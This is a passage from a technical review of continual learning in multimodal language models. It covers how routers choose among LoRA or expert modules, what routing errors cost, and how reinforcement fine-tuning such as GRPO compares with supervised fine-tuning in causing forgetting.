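Zhao and colleagues point out that the science score is higher than the 50.17% that a science module reached alone. They suggest that other modules answer some science questions better, and give the example of an optic nerve question that the pathology module got right and the science module got wrong. With 100 stored pairs per domain, the router sent 98.7% of science questions to the science module, and accuracy rose to 54.37%. Switching modules on the other 1.3% can change the score by at most 1.3 points, so such cases can't explain the whole gain, and the 50.17% probably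 comes from a different training run. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* lists higher scores for MR-LoRA, and in that version routing errors don't raise the science score. The mean is 69.6%, compared with 69.8% for a system that always uses the right module.

On the ability track, MR-LoRA's final scores were 35.0% for reading text, 33.1% for maths, 62.1% for visual perception and 29.3% for operating screens. The mean was 39.9%, compared with 35.7% for the original model and 23.8% for plain LoRA. Only the 7.5-point gain in maths is well outside the random variation of such small tests. The router sent only half of the text-reading questions to the text-reading module, but the score matched what that module achieved alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the maths and screen modules also being able to read text, since equations and web pages contain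 a lot of it.

### What the domains share and how the system chooses

Designs differ in how much the domains share. For contrastive models, *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (2024) introduced MoE-Adapters, which adds a pool of small networks, called experts, to a frozen CLIP and combines their outputs with weights that depend on the input. A separate selector predicts which dataset an image comes from, using one autoencoder per dataset. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector and then rebuilds it. One trained on satellite images rebuilds satellite vectors well and others badly, so the smallest error indicates the likely dataset.

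MoE-Adapters has a fixed number of experts. *DIMoE-Adapters* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds and removes experts during training. It copies a heavily used expert when its gradients become unusually erratic, and deletes experts that are rarely active and barely changing. Old experts stay frozen, but the method can still use them for a new dataset. It represents each dataset by a few clusters of image vectors, and at test time it picks the dataset whose clusters best fit the new image.

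*CMAP* (Mandalika, 2026) trains short prompts for each dataset instead of experts. These prompts are extra vectors that CLIP's layers process along with the input. To route an image, CMAP averages the text vectors of each dataset's class names and picks the dataset whose average is most similar to the image. This routing needs no training images, so it doesn't get worse when a dataset is small. CMAP trains 2.5 million weights, compared with 59.8 million for MoE-Adapters.

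These are the results on the 11 datasets of MTIL:

| Method | Transfer | Avg | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MoE-Adapters | 68.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| DIMoE-Adapters | 69.3 | 79.1 | 89.0 |
| CMAP (abstract) | 74.2 | 80.5 | 88.7 |
| CMAP (results section) | 73.6 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
| Separate model per dataset | | | 89.2 |

DIMoE-Adapters comes within 0.2 points of separately fine-tuned models, so it can have lost almost no accuracy to forgetting. CMAP's figures are harder to trust, partly because its abstract and results section disagree. The method also switches off its image prompts when confidence falls below the 20th percentile for the dataset's own training images. About a fifth of familiar images would then get little adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with a final score so close to that of separate models. CMAP's high Transfer score may partly reflect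 a different test setup, since an older method, DIKI, scores 92.9% on the Caltech photographs in Mandalika's comparison but 88.4% in Dong and colleagues'.

Among generative models, HiDe-LLaVA gives each domain its own module only in the top layer of the language model. The layers below share one module that fuses all the others. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Saturation*, show how much depends on the way this fusion works. The released code adds up the two LoRA factors separately and then multiplies the sums. For two modules, this gives

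$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms pair one domain's output directions with another domain's input directions, and neither domain's training produced them. With 34 modules, there are 1,122 of these cross terms and only 34 intended terms. Yi and colleagues removed the cross terms by averaging the complete products $B_kA_k$ instead. Even so, giving HiDe-LLaVA the correct domain every time raised its mean score on 34 tasks only from 44.4 to 45.3, because most of its layers don't depend on which domain is chosen.

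*CoPre-MoE* (Hu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) selects which experts to share across tasks by measuring what each expert does. It trains four small experts for each task. After the first task, it merges the two that most resemble existing shared experts into a common pool of four, then compresses the other two and keeps them private. Its final mean score was 73.9 on UCIT, a sequence of six tasks, with a backward transfer of −0.10, and 70.0 on the eight tasks of CoIN, with a backward transfer of 0.02. In the same comparison, HiDe-LLaVA scored 62.3 and 62.8, respectively.

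ModalPrompt, a prompt-based method for generative models, learned as little on the ability track as it had on the five domains. Its text-reading score was 31.0% after every stage, almost the same as the original model's 31.1%, so it had no gain in text reading to forget.

The router in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* works without stored examples or a second pass. After training a module, the developer freezes it and trains one extra vector per layer to detect the internal activity typical of that domain. This takes 100 steps on the domain's data. At test time, each layer compares every token with all these vectors and applies the module whose vector matches best, so different words in one answer can pass through different modules. On the five domains, this method averaged 69.7%, level with the higher figure for MR-LoRA.

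### The cost of a routing error

Suppose that the router picks the right module for a share $q$ of inputs. If the misrouted inputs are no harder than the rest, overall accuracy is

$$A = q\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

If the router chooses the right module for 95% of questions, and accuracy is 80% with the right module and 27% with the wrong one, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 27 = 77.35%. Routing errors lower accuracy by 2.65 points. If the wrong module were 75% accurate, they would lower it by only 0.25 points.

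Zhao and colleagues' pathology results fit this formula well. With 20 stored pairs per domain, 95.9% of pathology questions reached the right module and accuracy was 62.7%. With 10 pairs, the figures were 69.2% and 54.3%. Applying the formula to both cases and solving gives an accuracy of about 64% for the pathology module and 33% for the wrong ones, which is not far above the original model's 28%. These two values also predict the scores for 30, 50 and 100 stored pairs to within half a point.

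Using the wrong module often works about as well as using none. *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* tested this on InternVL2, a generative model with 8 billion weights, by keeping one module on for every test. The tests included an entailment task, which asks whether a picture supports a sentence, and document questions, which none of the modules had trained on.

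| Active module | Entailment | Hateful memes | Film genres | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 89.7 |
| Captions | 71.8 | 63.2 | 47.8 | 89.4 |
| Entailment | 84.2 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 89.6 |
| Hateful memes | 74.0 | 76.5 | 52.6 | 84.0 |
| Film genres | 69.3 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 89.4 |
| Chosen by router | 83.3 | 76.8 | 67.4 | 89.4 |

Other mix-ups are far more damaging. Yi and colleagues took six of the most frequent confusions in a 34-task system and deliberately sent the inputs to the wrong module. Scores fell by an average of 12.5 points compared with the system's normal output. The largest loss, 45 points, came from confusing two modules trained on different sets of ImageNet classes. But the score on GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, rose by 2.1 points when its questions went through the module for VQAv2, which covers similar material. *Dynamic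 Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) also reports that its router often confuses these two datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

An overall routing score can mislead. *Beyond Disjoint Tasks* (Xu, Su and colleagues) compared several routers on CoIN with the modules held fixed. One router was right for 84.2% of inputs and gave a mean accuracy of 54.3%, while another was right for 82.9% but gave only 32.7%. The paper's own router was right for 99.8% and reached 70.2%. Misrouting 17% of inputs can't lower accuracy by 37 points if both figures weight the tasks equally, since each misrouted question loses at most one correct answer. Most likely the routing score is averaged over questions and the accuracy over tasks, and the errors fell mainly on the small tasks. In a real system, those tasks could be the rare but important cases.

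Most published routing scores also come from easy tests. Yi and colleagues found that the wording of many benchmark questions is enough to identify their dataset. For example, one dataset's questions include the phrase "Reference OCR token:". On UCIT, a router that relies mostly on text matched 99.8% of inputs to the right task. Yi and colleagues built a harder benchmark, FLEX, with 34 tasks, where questions follow uniform templates and every answer format occurs in at least two datasets.

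On FLEX, a simple design with one module per task ranked the right module first for 83.8% of inputs and scored 54.6, compared with 60.0 under perfect routing. A better classifier raised the routing accuracy to 87.7% and the score to 56.1. Two other methods initially scored 8 to 10 points lower than they did under perfect routing, and the best replacement routers roughly halved that gap. Results on five domains as different as satellite photographs and stock charts are weak evidence of how well a router chooses among 34 similar ones.

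### Inputs from no trained domain, or from two

MR-LoRA's routing prompt has no option for "none of these", so the five-domain system would have to send any image to one of its five modules, and the answer would not show the user that the module was a poor match. If the system sent a holiday photograph to the finance module, it might answer a request for a caption with an option letter. A chest X-ray would probably go to the pathology module, whose description begins with medical imaging, although that module was trained on tissue slides.

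Several methods for CLIP send an image to the original model if it doesn't fit any known dataset well enough. This fallback preserves nearly all of CLIP's zero-shot ability. The Transfer score of DIMoE-Adapters, for example, is 0.1 points below CLIP's own. But the threshold is hard to set. If 5% of genuine satellite images fell back to the base model, accuracy on those questions would drop from about 81% to 32%, based on the five-domain figures for LLaVA, and overall satellite accuracy would fall by 2.4 points. A looser threshold avoids this loss but sends more unfamiliar images to a specialist. *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* acknowledges that its single threshold for all datasets will cause errors as the number of datasets grows.

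Dong and colleagues object that falling back to the original CLIP makes no use of what the system has learned since. They send unfamiliar images to an additional adapter that trains on every dataset in turn, and report better zero-shot results than the original CLIP's. Later training can overwrite what this shared adapter has learned, but that affects only images that aren't assigned to a domain's own module. Wang and Zhu blend the output of the most confident module with the original CLIP's, because a module is often overconfident about images it has never trained on.

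The results in the table above are encouraging for generative models. That router always applies some module, even to the documents, yet accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. However, three of the four modules hardly affected document questions even when always on, so a poor choice could do little damage. Modules that change the answer format would be riskier.

An input can also belong to two domains, such as a textbook diagram of a tissue sample. A router that picks one module has to ignore half of the problem. Soft routing applies all the modules at once, each with a weight $\alpha_k$:

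$$h = Wz + \sum_k \alpha_k B_kA_k z, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma s_j)}$$

Here $z$ is the vector entering the layer, $s_k$ is the router's score for domain $k$, and a larger $\gamma$ concentrates the weight on the top choice. Yi and colleagues' plain design scored 56.3 with a well-chosen $\gamma$ and 54.3 with only the top module. The top choice was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the contributions of related modules. But FLEX assigns each question to a single task, so this comparison doesn't measure how soft routing handles questions that need two kinds of expertise.

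### Objections and replies

Isolating modules prevents training on one domain from harming another, but it also limits useful transfer between them. On InternVL2, joint training beat the routed modules on three of four tasks, including entailment by 1.4 points and hateful memes by 1.5. Defenders of separate modules reply that they need not be completely isolated. DIMoE-Adapters lets new datasets use old experts, and CoPre-MoE keeps its shared pool active while it trains on a new task. The routed InternVL2 also scored 1.6 points higher on film genres than the film module alone, which may be a small case of transfer. In these designs, transfer is mostly from earlier domains to later ones, so learning to read maps can't improve a satellite module that was already frozen.

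Storage grows with every domain. A rank-128 module for all the linear layers of LLaVA's language model has about 320 million weights, or 0.64 gigabytes at two bytes each. A hundred such modules would take up 64 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the base model. At rank 8, they would take up only 4 gigabytes, and Zhao and colleagues' mean accuracy on the five domains fell by just two points at that rank. Many experts are also redundant. When Hu, Zhang and Zhou replaced some of a task's experts with the most similar ones from other tasks, accuracy stayed the same on three of the six tasks and fell by roughly a tenth on the others. By merging such experts, CoPre-MoE uses 68% fewer added weights than MoELoRA, an earlier mixture-of-experts method.

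A more basic objection is that sequential tuning at a low learning rate, as Li and colleagues ran it, came within half a point of MR-LoRA on the five domains. With the higher MR-LoRA scores, the gap is 2.7 points, mostly from science and pathology. For many developers, a gain of that size would not justify the added complexity. Control is a better reason to use modules. Sequential tuning worked on this sequence at this learning rate, but the next domain could cause more forgetting. With modules, the old weights cannot change, and if a hospital withdraws its data, the developer can delete the module trained on it and retrain the router. Each update still requires retesting the router on every old domain, because a changed router can bring forgetting back.

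Finally, these methods assume that training data arrive in separate domains. Xu and colleagues built sequences of ten tasks that reuse the same datasets, as might happen when different suppliers deliver data in turn. In one sequence, a router that compares inputs with each task's average vector chose correctly only 29.7% of the time. In the hardest sequence, where even individual examples recur, HiDe-LLaVA ended at 38.8%, while elastic weight consolidation, which keeps a single set of weights, reached 59.5%. When Xu and colleagues re-ran MR-LoRA on their mildest sequence, it scored 21.9%, below the untouched model's 27.2%. They were testing a competitor to their own method, and MR-LoRA depends on written descriptions that are hard to make distinct when tasks overlap, but the result is consistent with the other evidence that these methods do poorly on overlapping tasks.

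SOCiaL merges modules whose domains overlap. It models the distribution of each task's image and text vectors, and merges two tasks' modules if at least 60% of each task's training examples would look typical of the other. It then briefly trains the merged module on the current data. In the hardest sequence, this reduced ten modules to three and raised accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 62.8% for joint training. In the mildest sequence, accuracy was about 65% with any threshold from 10% to 60%, but at 70% the redundant modules stayed separate and accuracy fell to 41.8%. The default of 60% is therefore the last tested value before the drop, and a developer with different data would have to find where the drop begins.

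## Reinforcement learning and training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that people or other models wrote. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Several papers from 2025 report that models forget much less with reinforcement fine-tuning, even with a single set of weights and no stored data. Later experiments confirmed part of this, but also found task sequences on which reinforcement fine-tuning causes heavy forgetting, and cases where a model forgot less partly because it had learned less.

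### How GRPO updates a model

The most widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each question $x$, the model samples a group of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

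where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The weights then move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $a$. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used groups of eight answers, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. Suppose a model answers a question about a tissue slide eight times, always in the right format, and is correct twice. Two answers then have a reward of 1.0 and six have 0.1, so the mean is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of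 +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The next table gives the advantages for other numbers of correct answers.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If all eight answers fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question do not change the weights.

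Supervised fine-tuning does move the weights on a question the model always fails. Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and assume that only one answer counts as correct. A supervised step follows $\nabla\log p$. Averaged over many samples, a GRPO step follows

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\nabla\log p$$

The two are equal at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.001$ the GRPO step is only about a thirtieth as large.

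The format reward creates an exception. If all eight answers are wrong and one also breaks the format, that answer's advantage is −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference in reward. The model then learns only about format from that question, but the advantages are as large as if one answer had differed in correctness.

Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the current model samples. This penalty resembles distillation on the new domain's questions.

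### Results on seven tasks

Lai and colleagues trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on seven datasets in turn. The table lists the datasets in training order, with the model's accuracy on each at the end of the sequence.

| Dataset | Original | Joint supervised | Sequential supervised | Sequential GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
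| Text in images | 62.8 | 69.9 | 55.8 | 74.8 |
| Photographs by blind people | 45.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 |
| Everyday scenes (GQA) | 47.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Geometry | 37.7 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
| Pathology | 21.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Synthetic scenes | 41.1 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| Mean | 49.5 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 59.9 |

The paper reports a mean of 62.9 for joint training, but the seven scores average 61.5. By the paper's forgetting measure, supervised fine-tuning lost 10.4 points and GRPO lost 2.3. Adding these losses back to the final means gives average best scores of about 64 and 62, so the two methods learned similar amounts overall. On pathology, however, GRPO ended 21 points behind supervised fine-tuning.

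Geometry contributes 2.6 points to the gap of about 6 between the sequential methods, but forgetting doesn't explain the low supervised score on geometry, because joint training did just as badly. GRPO also dropped to 23.8% on geometry when Lai and colleagues trained the model to answer without writing out its reasoning first, so geometry problems evidently need the intermediate steps.

On MMMU's exam questions, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 40.1% with sequential supervised fine-tuning and rose to 54.2% with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder text-only test, it fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with sequential fine-tuning and rose to 48.3% with GRPO. In both tests, the model was told to reason before answering. When it was told to answer MMMU questions directly, joint supervised training lowered its score by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.3 with reasoning, but sequential supervised training still lowered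 it by 8.8. Some of the damage therefore seems specific to written-out reasoning, which most of these datasets do not include in their reference answers.

The pattern held in shorter sequences of three tasks. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, forgetting was 4.4 points with supervised training and 0.4 with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it was 7.1 points with supervised training and 0.2 with GRPO. Replaying 25% of the old data during supervised training reduced the smaller model's forgetting only to 2.8 points.

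### Was it the learning rate?

The supervised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 24, while the reinforcement runs used 10⁻⁶ and 512. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the methods at the same learning rate, and every result comes from a single run. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, the same tenfold reduction in learning rate eliminated most forgetting without reinforcement learning. A large part of the reported advantage could therefore come from the training settings.

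*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning across different learning rates and lengths of training. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GRPO caused little forgetting throughout, while the results of supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on the settings. High learning rates improved its accuracy on the training domain but caused catastrophic forgetting in others. GRPO therefore seems to tolerate a poor choice of learning rate better. CIFAR-10 may make forgetting look easier to avoid than it is, since a modern model already recognises most of its pictures, and GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group is correct.

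The same paper tested for damage inside the vision encoder. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, then isolated the two vision encoders and retrained them. The encoder from the supervised run still did worse than the original encoder, while the one from the GRPO run did about as well as the original. A bias towards certain answers cannot explain this, because the test no longer used the fine-tuned language model. Longer retraining might have closed the gap.

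In text-only models, careful tuning can remove the difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had forgotten a great deal during supervised fine-tuning on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere. In another experiment, on choosing software tools, the settings with the best new-task score beat a gentler run by only 1.0 point but retained 9.3 points less of the model's earlier ability.

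### Selective updates

Lai and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the zero advantages described above. GRPO changes the weights mainly on questions that the model sometimes gets right, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards every reference answer, even those far beyond its current ability. As evidence, they report that training was stable on questions the original model had answered correctly at least once, while on questions it had never answered correctly, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

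This experiment shows which questions are useful for learning, but not whether the rest cause forgetting. A related experiment gives mixed evidence. When Lai and colleagues removed the questions on which no trial answer earned a reward, forgetting over the seven tasks rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, even though the removal should have made the updates safer. On a two-task sequence, however, the filtered data caused 0.3 points of forgetting, compared with 0.8 for a random selection of the same size.

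### Small divergence from the earlier model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer a different explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). As Lai and colleagues summarise it, the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting, and reinforcement learning favours solutions with a small divergence.

An invented example shows why sampling has this effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer in ordinary wording 10% of the time, in unusual wording 0.1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Rewarding correct answers can make the model always right while keeping the two wordings in their original ratio. Its divergence from the original model is then $-\ln 0.101 = 2.3$, the smallest value possible for a model that is always right. If every reference answer uses the unusual wording, supervised training moves the model towards using only that wording, which would also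 make it always right but with a divergence of $-\ln 0.001 = 6.9$.

The explicit KL penalty seems to matter less than this effect of sampling. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes reduced forgetting in text-only models to training on the model's own answers, not to the penalty. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, mean accuracy on the seven tasks hardly changed, at 59.5%, but training became unstable on the last three tasks and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints. The score with reasoning prompts also fell from 86.6% to 74.2% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, so the penalty may still protect some general abilities.

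Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that the penalty measures divergence on the wrong questions. A model can stay close to its earlier version on driving scenes and still change its answers about satellite photographs. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}HD}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $D$ is the mean divergence per token on the *old* task's questions. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 allows a drop of at most 10 points. At 0.01 the bound reaches 100 points and guarantees nothing.

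Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. In groups where every answer earned the full reward, they measured how far each answer had drifted from the model of the previous stage, and found that drift varied widely. Rewarding only the low-drift answers in these groups reduced forgetting, while rewarding only the high-drift answers increased it.

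The intervention is good evidence that divergence affects forgetting. It does not show that groups with equal rewards caused the forgetting in ordinary GRPO, because GRPO makes no updates from such groups and the intervention added those updates. The result also counts against selective updates as a complete explanation, since adding updates that favoured answers close to the earlier model reduced forgetting.

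### The source of the training answers

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, separate the effects of the training method from those of the training data. They cut photographs into nine pieces and trained Qwen2.5-VL to put them back in order, a task on which the original model scored zero. Besides GRPO, they tried supervised fine-tuning on three sets of answers: solutions alone, solutions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct answers with reasoning from the GRPO-trained model. Every supervised run started from the original model. The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight version. In the locating test, the model must find an object from a description.

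| Training | Steps | Puzzles | Locating objects | Documents | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Supervised, solutions only | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Supervised, GRPO answers | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

The three supervised runs used the same training settings, so the learning rate cannot explain the differences among them. Training on answers from the GRPO-trained model prevented most of the loss in locating objects. The remaining gap between this run and GRPO might come from the learning rate, which was again ten times higher for supervised training.

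Much of the damage from the solutions-only data was a change in answer format. When asked for an object's coordinates, the fine-tuned model often gave a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles. Its score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, fell from 62.8% to zero, far below chance.

Zhang and colleagues found that the original model assigned higher probability to the GRPO answers than to GPT-4o's reasoning. They connect this to a symmetry in the gradient product, which also determines whether two domains interfere. A small training step on one example changes the log-probability of a second by about as much as a step on the second would change that of the first. If learning earlier material made a puzzle answer more likely, then training on that answer should also make the earlier material more likely. The argument is suggestive, but an answer's high probability comes from all of pretraining,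 so it does not guarantee that training on the answer will support any particular skill, such as locating objects.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations overlap, because training a model on its own answers usually also keeps it close to its earlier version. The following experiments would give different results depending on which explanation matters most.

| Experiment | If selective updates matter | If divergence matters | If the source of answers matters |
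|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on reference answers, but only for questions the model sometimes gets right | Less forgetting | Less only if divergence falls | No change |
| Supervised training on the model's own answers to all questions | No change | Less only if divergence falls | Less forgetting |
| Two methods compared at equal divergence on old questions | Can still differ | Equal forgetting | Can still differ |

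The puzzle experiment is similar to the one in the middle row and showed less forgetting. But text representing earlier knowledge also stayed more probable under training on GRPO answers, so the experiment fits the divergence explanation too. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own answers help but aren't necessary, since reference answers worked well at a low learning rate.

Divergence in a model's outputs may be a better indicator of forgetting than the distance between its weights before and after training. Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved in several ways and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that did not. A decisive comparison of training methods would need several learning rates for each method and models with equal accuracy on the new task.

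### Forgetting less by learning less

In *Taming the Implicit*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the eight stages of the MLLM-CL benchmark, which range from interpreting satellite photographs to operating on-screen interfaces. The forgetting columns show the average drop in performance after the seventh stage, maths, and after the eighth.

| Method | Mean right after own stage | Final mean | Forgetting after maths | Final forgetting |
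|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.67 | 60.13 | −39.38 | −10.54 |
| GRPO | 60.41 | 54.70 | −5.77 | −5.96 |
| RLOO | 61.21 | 56.11 | −3.52 | −6.53 |
| RAPO | 60.05 | 59.38 | −0.63 | −1.32 |

GRPO forgot a little over half as much as supervised fine-tuning, but its final score was 5.4 points lower because it had learned 10 points less to begin with. Choosing between the two methods by forgetting alone would therefore give the worse final model.

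The supervised model also recovered about 29 points during the last stage without seeing any old data. Much of the collapse after maths was therefore probably a temporary change in how the model answered, like the one Zhu and colleagues saw after counting. If the sequence had ended with maths, GRPO would have looked far better than supervised fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues' own method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), builds on RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers. RAPO reduces the influence of questions whose sampled answers have widely varying advantages, and it draws most of each batch from questions it classes as low-risk. Compared with RLOO, it cut final forgetting by 80% and lowered accuracy right after each stage by only 1.2 points. However, questions with little variation in reward also produce small updates.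 A comparison with RLOO at a lower learning rate would help show whether RAPO picks safer updates or mostly makes smaller ones.

### Newer tasks and new classes

Luo and colleagues suspected that reinforcement fine-tuning had looked safe partly because the test datasets were old. Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before their model, which may have learned similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues therefore chose five datasets from 2025, covering medical books, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts, and trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on them in turn. GSPO is another variant of GRPO. The last column averages scores on 11 general tests.

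| Method | Mean right after own stage | Final mean | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 34.45 | 59.50 |
| Supervised | 62.77 | 40.30 | 44.89 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 53.09 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 50.90 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 64.30 |

Training with GRPO again caused about half as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, but the model still lost 11 points on the trained tasks and 6 on the general tests. Its final navigation score was 15.3%, below the original model's 20.8%.

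Luo and colleagues' method, CPO, marks the weights that moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them, much as RegLoRA does in supervised training. When the same number of weights was chosen at random, the final mean was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. Even with CPO, the score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about ordinary scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

A separate method with almost the same name as RAPO comes from Lou and colleagues in Hong Kong. Their RaPO, or Retention-aware Policy Optimization, turns their finding about drift into a reward. For an answer of $m$ tokens, drift is the mean log-ratio between the current model $\pi_t$ and the model from the previous stage $\pi_{t-1}$, with negative values set to zero:

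$$d(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_t(a_s\mid x,a_{<s})}{\pi_{t-1}(a_s\mid x,a_{<s})}\right)$$

The total reward is the task reward plus $0.5\,e^{-20d(a)}$. Two correct answers with drifts of 0.01 and 0.10 have total rewards of 1.41 and 1.07. GRPO would reward them equally, but RaPO gives a higher reward to the one closer to the earlier model. RaPO also keeps a running estimate of the reward's spread across stages, so that the size of the advantages doesn't jump when the task changes.

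Lou and colleagues tested it on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with five labelled examples per class. In one setting, each of ten stages introduced 20 new classes. In the other, the classes stayed the same while the image style changed over six stages.

| Method | New classes: final accuracy | New classes: forgetting | New image domains: final accuracy | New image domains: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
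| Supervised | 64.49 | 39.83 | 63.09 | 1.34 |
| GRPO | 74.67 | 20.02 | 64.54 | 0.31 |
| RaPO | 85.92 | 4.69 | 66.27 | 0.17 |
| GRPO, joint training | 91.50 | | 68.46 | |

When only the images changed, even supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting. New answers caused far more forgetting than new image styles, which fits the earlier evidence that training biases a model towards the kind of answer it was most recently trained to give.

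*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting in robot models. Keeping forgetting low also depended on using LoRA and a large pretrained model.

### When the model is too weak to earn rewards

GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains a correct answer about 8% of the time. At 0.1%, it does so less than 1% of the time. When Lai and colleagues filtered their data for the seven-task sequence, they kept only 42.5% of the pathology questions, because no trial answer to the others had earned a reward. This probably explains much of GRPO's 21-point deficit on pathology.

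Rewarding partial success can help. The original model never solved a whole jigsaw puzzle, but Zhang and colleagues also rewarded the share of pieces in the right place, so some wrong answers scored higher than others. After training with GRPO, the model solved 75% of the puzzles, though this took 68 times as many steps as supervised training on the solutions. Many medical questions have no natural way to give partial credit.

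Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, start by giving the model most of the answer:

1. Early in training, the prompt includes nearly the whole reference answer, and the model only has to finish it.
2. The given part shrinks steadily. For a 20-token answer, the model might receive 15 tokens at one point and 5 later on.
3. The similarity to the reference answer that an attempt needs to earn a reward rises over time.
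4. Once the given part has disappeared, the model has to produce complete answers by itself.

A second component gives more weight to difficult examples. In tests on medical images and geometry, Yan and colleagues report that accuracy was competitive with supervised fine-tuning and that the model retained its general abilities much better. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning instead, but that can cause the forgetting they want to avoid.

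### Self-distillation and other cheaper routes

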